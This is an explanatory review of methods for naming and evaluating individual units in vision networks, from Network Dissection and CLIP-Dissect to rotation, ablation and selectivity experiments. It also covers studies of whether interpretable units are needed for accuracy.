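Broden merges five existing data sets and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. People had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, with an average of 38 images per scene concept and 59,250 per colour.

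The procedure for a unit *k* is as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T<sub>k</sub> that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between known positions. AlexNet's last convolutional maps are only 13 × 13.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T<sub>k</sub>. These form the unit's binary mask, M<sub>k</sub>.
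5. For each concept *c*, compare this mask with the mask of labelled pixels, L<sub>c</sub>, by their intersection over union: IoU = Σ|M<sub>k</sub> ∩ L<sub>c</sub>| / Σ|M<sub>k</sub> ∪ L<sub>c</sub>|. The sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as *c*.
6. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.
7. Count the different concepts among a layer's detectors. Fifteen building units add only one to this total, called the number of unique detectors.

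Suppose a unit fires on 200 pixels, a concept covers 300 pixels, and they share 60 pixels. The union contains 200 + 300 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the IoU is 60/440 = 0.14. The unit easily passes the IoU threshold, although 70% of its firing is outside the concept and it misses 80% of the concept.

### How demanding is 0.04?

For small concepts, the threshold of 0.04 is lax. If the unit and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels and share only 77, the IoU is 77/1,923, or just over 0.04. A unit can therefore be named after a concept even when more than 92% of its active pixels fall outside that concept. This overlap is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of about 0.0025. But the procedure picks the best match from more than a thousand names, so some will score above 0.0025 by luck.

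The same threshold is hard to pass for large concepts. A unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels can't score above 0.5/10 = 0.05 on a concept that covers 10% of them, even if all its firing is inside the concept. To exceed 0.04, about 81% of its firing must be inside. If the concept covers 12.5% or more, no unit can pass. These limits are approximate because a unit may fire more or less often on the images used for a given category. A unit can therefore have a low IoU because it is a poor detector or only because the concept is large.

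Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the threshold is better suited to comparing networks than to deciding whether to name a particular unit after a concept. Even good detectors overlap their concepts only partly. The 30 units that they show on their project page, chosen as clear examples from three networks, have IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293.

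### Checking the names with people

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues started from phrases that people had written after looking at each unit's top image patches. They counted a unit as interpretable if other raters agreed with the human phrase. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 of the 256 units qualified. Raters then saw 15 highlighted patches with either a human phrase or the automatic label, without knowing which, and judged whether it described most of the patches. They accepted 91% of the human phrases and 71% of the automatic labels.

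The automatic method therefore gave about 138 of the 256 units a name that people found fitting. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, reports the results by type of concept.

| Type of concept | Interpretable units in conv5 | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
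| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were least reliable for textures. In the first layer, where most units respond to colours and textures, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, against 82% of the human phrases. This is partly because the procedure can only assign labels from Broden's list. One unit that people described as "horizontal lines" got the label "crosswalk".

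Researchers have mainly used the method to compare networks, as in the rotation experiment mentioned earlier. With it, Bau and colleagues also found that the training task strongly affects how many detectors form.

### Units that respond to several concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit one name, but many units respond to more than one thing. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a unit that fired on car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. These parts may share a shape that has no name, or the unit may combine unrelated patterns. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

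In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single name with a logical formula that uses AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a unit fires on 100 pixels, of which 40 are water and another 40 are river, and each concept covers 100 pixels. "Water" alone has an IoU of 40/160 = 0.25, while "water OR river" has an IoU of 80/220 = 0.36. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. They kept the ten best formulas, extended each with one more concept, and repeated these steps up to a maximum of ten concepts per formula.

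They applied this to the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, which has 512 units. The average IoU was 0.059 with single names and 0.099 with the longest formulas. That increase is weak evidence, because a search with more options can't find a worse match. Individual cases are more convincing. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The unit detects sports grounds, and "bullring" was the closest single name.

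Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. One meaningful unit, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Others were narrower than any available label, such as one with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A list of unrelated words can come from a polysemantic unit or from a coherent one that the vocabulary doesn't cover, and a person had to look at the images to tell which.

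Later work has addressed two weaknesses of this approach. First, a beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates that would have become good after another extension. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives a search that rules out only formulas that are provably worse. Second, the formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided a unit's activations into several ranges and found a formula for each. The weaker activations matter because classifiers that take the unit as input use them too.

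### Names from an open vocabulary

All these methods need pixel-by-pixel labels. As *CoSy* (2024) points out, they also mainly suit convolutional units, since a unit without an activation map can't be compared with the labeled regions. A 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the human outlines with the output of a segmentation network, but it could still use only the concepts the segmentation network had learned.

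*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to remove the need for outlines. It takes any set of unlabelled images and any list of phrases, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every phrase against every image, and the method records how strongly the unit responds to each image, averaged over its activation map. It then names the unit with the phrase whose scores best match those responses. The paper's preferred measure of this match rewards phrases that fit the images on which the unit is most active and penalises phrases that fit most images, so that general words such as "photo" aren't chosen for every unit.

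The method no longer checks where in the image a unit fires, so if a unit responds to the road under cars, "car" and "road" may fit its images equally well. In return, it takes only four minutes to label five layers of a common network, and it works on vision transformers.

Most units have no known correct name, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct names are the class names. They compared it with Network Dissection on a scene classifier, restricting both methods to Broden's images and concepts. Of the 267 units whose class was in the concept list, CLIP-Dissect named 58% exactly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the human labels. This test is strict because it counts near-synonyms as errors, but output units are probably the easiest to name, since training forces each one to match a nameable class. For 500 randomly chosen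 units, raters found the CLIP-Dissect label a good match for 65.5% on average.

Other methods write a description instead of choosing one from a list. MILAN (2022) is a captioning model trained on descriptions that people wrote for sets of top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng found that its descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. Describe-and-Dissect needs no such training. It uses a captioning model to describe the image crops that activate a unit and a language model to summarise the captions.

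*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names a unit by repeatedly proposing and testing concepts. In each round, a language model receives the concepts tried so far, with their scores, and proposes another. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three highest-scoring concepts. One unit's starting label was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated the unit more, and the summary step produced "physical exercise". Because the method keeps every score, it can also show that several unrelated concepts activate the same unit.

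### Why the top images can mislead

Most of these methods, and most of the human checks, focus on the images that activate a unit most, which reveal little about how the unit responds to other images containing the concept. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found units that detected 59 of the annotated parts when they used the top ten images per class, but only 34 when they used average precision over every instance, which also counts false alarms.

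*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires only on the three pets, and the paper compares four labels for it.

| Label | Share of firing images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that fire the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
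| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the images that make a unit fire can measure only the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". They can reject a label that is plainly wrong, but they can't tell when one is too broad. The 71% for Network Dissection and the 65.5% for CLIP-Dissect both come from such raters.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures of label quality on units in vision and language models. They took the correct concept for a unit and either removed half of its positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding false ones. A sound measure should fall in both cases. The share of images activating a unit that fit its label did not fall for any unit when they added false labels. Five measures passed both tests: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall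 curve. The result supports Network Dissection's choice of IoU, but not its threshold of 0.04.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, so they also checked how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels on units with known meanings. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the share of images that fit the label among those that activate the unit. IoU probably loses some accuracy because it reduces the unit's activation to on or off.

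The choice of measure can change how good the newest methods look. The *CoSy* benchmark generates pictures of a unit's label and computes an AUC, the chance that one of these pictures activates the unit more than a control image does. Zaigrajew and colleagues reported this AUC and also the correlation, over real images, between the unit's activation and how well each image fits the label according to another vision-language model. The INVERT method looks for the label with the highest AUC on labelled images. These are their results for 100 units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet.

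| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 |

An AUC of 0.97 suggests that the naming problem is nearly solved, but a correlation of 0.081 suggests that the label predicts very little of what the unit does. The AUC probably overstates how good the labels are. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, this type of measure often failed to penalise labels that were too narrow, so a label can score highly even if it names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts. LINE also searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, which is close to what the benchmark measures. The correlation may understate how good the labels are, since the second model's ratings of fit are noisy. Using the correlation also changes the ranking, with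 Describe-and-Dissect scoring higher than LINE on two networks trained on scenes.

### How many images does a label need?

A label also depends on which images the researcher uses. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced ImageNet photographs with the small images in CIFAR-100, the similarity between their labels and the true class names fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) bounds how far a measured score can be from the true one. For IoU computed over whole images, the error is at most √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n) with probability 1 − δ, where C is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of images in which the unit fires or the concept appears. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.04 takes about 3,400 such images per concept. This is a worst-case guarantee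 and typical errors will be smaller, but a score just above the 0.04 threshold is still weak evidence for a rare concept. AUC needs even more data when concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand shows the concept, AUC needs about a thousand times as many images as plain accuracy for the same guarantee.

Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of possible labels. They draw many random samples from the available images, name the unit using each sample, and collect the resulting names. The set includes the best name with a guaranteed probability. A unit that gets "lamp" every time has a more dependable name than one whose name varies among "lamp", "ceiling" and "hotel room".

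A naming method needs images that don't strongly activate a unit, not just more images that do. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) therefore pairs each of the 30 images that most activate a unit with the most similar image that activates it less than average. If the unit activates for a bird in flight but not for a similar bird on a branch, the label "bird" is too broad. A vision-language model uses both sets of images to propose labels. Automatic naming methods chose these labels about 30% more often than labels based on the top images alone, and the chosen labels predicted the units' behaviour more faithfully.

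## Are interpretable units needed for accuracy?

Networks with many units that match nameable concepts often classify better than networks with few. Accuracy might depend on these units, or the same kind of training might produce both. To find out, researchers have mixed a network's units together, removed them, and penalised certain kinds of unit during training, then measured accuracy. A network can be just as accurate when very few of its units match a concept. But a trained network does rely on the units it has, and removing a few can ruin its recognition of a single class.

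### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues tested a 2013 claim that a random combination of a network's high-level units is as interpretable as any single unit. If so, mixing the units should not change how many match concepts.

Bau and colleagues used the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. At each position in an image *x*, the layer's 256 units give a vector of activations, f(x). They filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers and adjusted its columns until each had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others. Multiplying by the resulting matrix, Q, rotates the activation vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Each entry of Qf(x) is a mixture of all 256 original activations.

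They then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures and counted the unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that at least one mixture matched. The mixtures had 80% fewer than the original units. When they rotated the layer only part of the way, the number fell gradually as the angle grew. The original units therefore lie along unusual directions, which training must have produced.

In the longer version of the work, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an object network. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more. Some mixtures still looked convincing. The images that most activated the best "head" mixture appeared highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Someone who looked only at the top images could easily conclude that mixtures are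 as meaningful as single units.

The rotation has no effect on accuracy, and the proof takes one line. Let g stand for all the later layers, so that the network's output is g(f(x)). The transpose of Q, written Q<sup>T</sup>, reverses the rotation. Define new later layers by g′(r) = g(Q<sup>T</sup>r). For every image,

g′(Qf(x)) = g(Q<sup>T</sup>Qf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The two networks give identical outputs, including identical mistakes, although one has 80% fewer unique detectors in this layer.

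One might object that g′ merely undoes the damage before doing anything else. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked whether later layers could learn from rotated activations without being told Q. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooled output of conv5 and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. (The network had started at 50.3%, so retraining helped in both cases.)

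This proves that accuracy does not require units that match concepts, but it does not prove that a network can have such units without losing accuracy under every kind of training. The experiment starts with a network that was free to learn any code and then destroys the alignment it happened to have. It may be impossible to do the opposite and rotate a network so that every concept has its own unit. A rotation can align 256 units with at most 256 directions, all at right angles to one another, but a network may represent more than 256 concepts, or represent related ones such as "furry" and "brown" along directions that are close together. Giving each concept its own unit would then require a different code, which might lose information.

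The result also doesn't mean that all directions are equivalent during training. A network's nonlinear steps act on each unit separately, so they would give different results on rotated activations. This is probably part of why units match concepts.

### Training conditions that change the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues also trained the same AlexNet in several ways. Three runs from different random starting weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors, so differences much larger than those between these runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

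Adding batch normalisation raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. This technique rescales each unit's activations during training so that they keep a similar average and spread, which speeds up learning. Bau and colleagues suggested that it makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, with much the same effect as the random rotation. (Concept whitening, a training method covered in the next section, uses a rotation to turn the axes towards chosen concepts instead.)

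The half-point gain in accuracy came with less interpretability, but AlexNet trained with dropout was more accurate and had more object detectors than AlexNet trained without it. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The standard AlexNet uses it in the layers after the convolutional ones. Without it, accuracy fell to 49.2%, and conv5 had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors.

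The effect of dropout also depends on the layer it is applied to. Zhou, Sun and colleagues later applied it to conv5 itself, dropping half of the units in each training batch (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018). The network had far fewer interpretable units and was 2 points less accurate. A technique can therefore move accuracy and interpretability in the same direction or in opposite directions.

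When Bau and colleagues widened the conv5 layer from 256 units to 768, they found many more unique detectors, but accuracy was about 0.5 points lower than in the standard network. They had also replaced the large layers after conv5 with global average pooling, so the extra units may not have caused the loss. When Zhou and colleagues also widened all the earlier convolutional layers except the first, accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than in the standard network. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Perhaps the network already had detectors for the concepts that help it recognise scenes.

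The training task strongly affects which concepts a network's units detect. Some networks learn without human labels, for example by reassembling scrambled images or adding colour to grey ones. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the network that learned to add colour had almost no colour detectors because its input contained no colour. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and continued training it on scenes. About 54% of its conv5 units kept their concepts, while others changed, such as a white dog detector that became a waterfall detector. The final network was almost exactly as accurate as one trained on scenes from the start.

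### More detectors and better transfer

Even if a network's detectors depend on its training task, their number might still indicate how useful its activations are for other tasks. Bau and colleagues tested this on action40, a set of photographs of people doing things such as fishing and gardening. For each of their networks, they trained a linear SVM on the activations of the last convolutional layer and compared the SVM's accuracy with the number of unique object detectors in that layer. Networks with more object detectors generally did better.

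The best network, ResNet-152, was an exception. It did better on action40 when first trained on ImageNet than on scenes, although the scene version had more unique object detectors. Bau and colleagues proposed that the concepts a network detects also have to suit the new task. This fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that networks trained on scenes transferred better to two scene datasets, while networks trained on ImageNet transferred better to a dataset of object categories.

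The correlation is weak evidence that detectors improve accuracy, because the networks differed in many other ways. They formed two clusters, one trained with human labels and one without. Labels could have increased both the number of detectors and the accuracy, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Deeper networks also tended to have more detectors and higher accuracy. Comparing the number of detectors is also a problem because, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a layer with more units will have more detectors even if the share of units that match concepts stays the same.

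The rotation experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that the detectors themselves improve accuracy. An ordinary linear SVM is rotation-invariant, so rotating the last layer of the best network would remove most of its detectors without changing its score on action40. The score must therefore depend on something that survives rotation, such as which patterns the layer as a whole can distinguish.

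### Class selectivity is not concept detection

Unlike rotation, which tests what an equivalent network could do without, removing units shows which ones a particular network uses. In these experiments, often called ablations, researchers set a unit's activation to zero for every image and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this by the class selectivity index,

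selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>−max</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>−max</sub>),

where μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its average activation on all the other classes. The index is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

A unit can detect a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity. Suppose six of ten classes are animals, and a unit has activation 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else. Then μ<sub>max</sub> is 1 and μ<sub>−max</sub> is 5/9, so the selectivity index is only 0.29. A unit could also have an index of 1 because it responds to a single class through a pattern that nobody can name. Evidence about class selectivity therefore doesn't settle whether concept detectors matter. Morcos and colleagues stated that they had not tested selectivity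 for features.

In networks trained on handwritten digits, on the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, where concept detectors are most common, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

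In the same work, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks that had learned the real labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of identical design, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made units less class-selective but increased the total information they carried about the classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that good networks tend to spread information over many units, and that methods focused on highly selective units may be misleading.

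### Single classes can depend on a few units

Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a unit. One unit in their scene network responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms, but only from 50.6% to 50.4% over all 365 classes. A 23-point loss in one class lowers that average by only 0.06 points.

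Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and removing any one of more than half the units in conv5 lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will always be partly due to chance, so the absolute size of these drops is less informative than a comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and removed random directions in the same way. This generally caused a smaller drop in the worst-affected class, so the network's units are more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them.

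Removing a more class-selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class but less to overall accuracy, so the two groups' results are compatible. A unit's overlap with a named concept also predicted damage to single classes, but less strongly, probably because a concept such as "bed" contributes to several classes.

A unit's concepts can help predict which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks, using each unit's overlap with every concept in the Broden collection as input. On units from two other networks, it picked the worst-affected of the 365 classes 38.7% of the time. The concept scores therefore provide some information about what a unit does in the network, as well as which images activate it.

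Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, went on to remove groups of units from VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained on the same 365 scene classes. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognising ski resorts. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

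| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts leaves the network hardly able to recognise them, but barely affects its accuracy on other classes. If only those 20 units are kept, the network still recognises ski resorts but almost nothing else. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units were ranked using training images and accuracy was measured on different images, so lucky choices of units can't explain the result.

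The researchers chose these units for their importance, though, not for having clear names. The experiment therefore shows that a class depends on few units, but not that those units must be interpretable. The researchers also found that units ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. This is another reason to distinguish concept detection from class selectivity. A tree detector is easy to name because it responds to trees, which also makes it useful for recognising many kinds of scene rather than just one.

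None of these ablations allowed the network to adapt. If removing a bed detector damages performance, then this network uses that detector, but another network might recognise bedrooms equally well without any unit devoted to beds.

### Training class selectivity up and down

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. A network normally learns by minimising a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted from this loss α times the average class selectivity of all units in the convolutional layers, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The network can adapt throughout training, so its final accuracy shows how well it can do with a given amount of selectivity.

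Twenty copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, were trained at each setting of α on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. With no penalty on selectivity, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to its original level only when selectivity had fallen to 0.12, and stronger penalties lowered it further. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

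Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy. Even the smallest reward measurably lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest lowered it to about 25%. This may be because the reward discourages units from responding to features that several classes share, such as edges or fur, even though detecting those features helps with many classes.

The penalty might simply move a network's selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, as in the rotated code. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixture with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures. The maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which are close to the output, where the classes have to be separated.

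This is much stronger evidence than ablation that a network doesn't need class-selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, argues that studying the class selectivity of single neurons may mislead researchers. But their experiments don't show whether networks need concept detectors, because an animal detector with a selectivity of 0.29 could remain under a penalty that eliminates units for individual species. Settling the question would require penalising or rewarding overlap with named concepts instead of classes.

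Later work found that class selectivity does matter in some circumstances. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it is important for learning during the first few passes through the training images, even if the finished network could work without it. The paper also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors, while less selective networks were more robust to natural disturbances. Accuracy on clean test images would not reveal either effect.

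### Do larger and more accurate networks have clearer units?

Most experiments so far used networks that are now small and old. A larger network could in principle have clearer units, because it has room to give each concept its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

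The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their ImageNet accuracy ran from about 60% to 85%, but participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference. Units in ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the most modern designs in the study, were slightly harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

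The 80% figure is also optimistic, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th and 1st percentiles of the unit's activations, performance fell sharply. People's impressions of a unit, like labels based on its top images, often don't fit its weaker activations.

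Three years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in this test (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026). They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which should have made the examples nearly useless. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original study, participants were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so the transformer's result is further above its new baseline. Small differences between networks in the original study are therefore unreliable, but its main finding, that larger networks bring no large improvement, doesn't depend on them.

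Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that did not ask participants to choose between two images. In one, participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to respond. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Using these features matters when comparing networks, because one network may mix unrelated concepts within its units more than another does.

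The study compared six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S learned from ImageNet labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as backbones for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. In the table, chance is 50 for the location score and 0.19 for the description score, which measures how well participants' words fit the images. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

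| Network | Location | Description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on every measure. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to these scores, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last in location and agreement.

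The researchers' method of choosing features may have favoured ViT-S and ViT-B, the two networks trained on labels. For each of 559 ImageNet images, they tested the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's choice of an ImageNet class. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to predict those same classes, so their most important features may correspond to familiar categories more often. A comparison based on another task would show how much of the gap this explains.

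Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between clarity and performance in classification, segmentation or grouping the parts of an object. They concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. With only six networks, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations with classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those with segmentation between −0.54 and −0.77. These results rule out a strong tendency for better networks to be clearer, but better networks may still have a moderate tendency to be less clear.

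Clarity was much more closely related to how concentrated a feature's response was. Networks whose features respond to small regions of an image had clearer features, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. A small region may be easier to point to and name. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units, so it may hold between networks but not within them, or only for features from sparse autoencoders.

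DINOv3 was trained with an objective that encourages local features. It scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the location task and is also one of the most capable networks in the study. This suggests that training can make features clearer without making a network less useful, but the two models differ in other ways. A proper test would be to train the same network with and without that objective and compare accuracy and features.

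## Training each unit to carry one concept

Training determines which concepts a network's units match, so researchers have tried to control the match by adding a term to the loss or a module to the network. Unlike concept bottleneck models, most of these methods let later layers use every unit, including those with no assigned concept. Accuracy often rises or falls by a point or two, but few comparisons isolate the effect of the added term. A more serious problem is that a unit can satisfy the added term while responding to something that appears alongside its concept rather than to the concept itself.

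### One object part per unit

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each unit in the last convolutional layers to detect one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without anyone marking the parts. They assumed that a part detector should be active in only one place, and that a unit active in many places is more likely to detect a texture.

For a unit whose map has n × n positions, they defined n² + 1 templates, each describing an ideal map. There is one positive template for each position where the part might be. If the part is at position μ, the template's value at a position d steps away, counted horizontally and vertically, is

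t = τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1),

where τ is a small positive constant. The remaining template is for images of other categories and has the value −τ everywhere. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their values.

On a 4 × 4 map, a positive template has the value τ at μ, 0 at the adjacent positions and −τ everywhere else. Suppose a unit assigned to cats has activation 5 at a cat's head and 3 at its hind legs, three steps away. The template centred on the head gives a fit of 5τ − 3τ = 2τ. The fit would rise to 5τ if the unit stopped responding to the legs. For a picture of a dog, the all-negative template applies, so an activation of 5 gives a fit of −5τ and a map with no activation gives 0.

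The filter loss combines these fits over the unit's maps X and the templates T:

Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ<sub>T</sub> p(T) Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x|T) log[p(x|T) / p(x)],

where p(x|T) is proportional to the exponential of the fit. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is high when each map clearly fits one template and low when the maps fit several templates equally well. Minimising the loss therefore reduces two kinds of uncertainty: whether the image belongs to the unit's category, and where the part is.

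In training, the unit's category is whichever one activates it most. For each image, the network finds the peak of the unit's activation map and uses the template centred there as a mask, so that only activation near the peak reaches the next layer. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce both the filter loss and the ordinary classification loss. A unit that at first responds slightly more to cats' heads than to their legs can end up responding only to heads.

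Zhang and colleagues measured how often a unit's active region overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2, a much stricter threshold than Network Dissection's 0.04. For VGG-16, the average rate rose from 0.495 to 0.770. Some of this gain may come from the mask, which trims each map to one compact area. But the mask doesn't move the peak, and the spread in the distance between the peak and landmarks such as the head also fell, from 14.4% to 8.5% of the image diagonal, averaged over 30 kinds of animal.

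The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The table shows results on six kinds of animal from the Pascal VOC photographs.

| Network | One animal or not: ordinary | With filter loss | Which of six animals: ordinary | With filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 96.82% | 94.17% | 81.93% | 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 97.74% | 95.47% | 78.15% | 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 95.39% | 89.71% | 91.60% |

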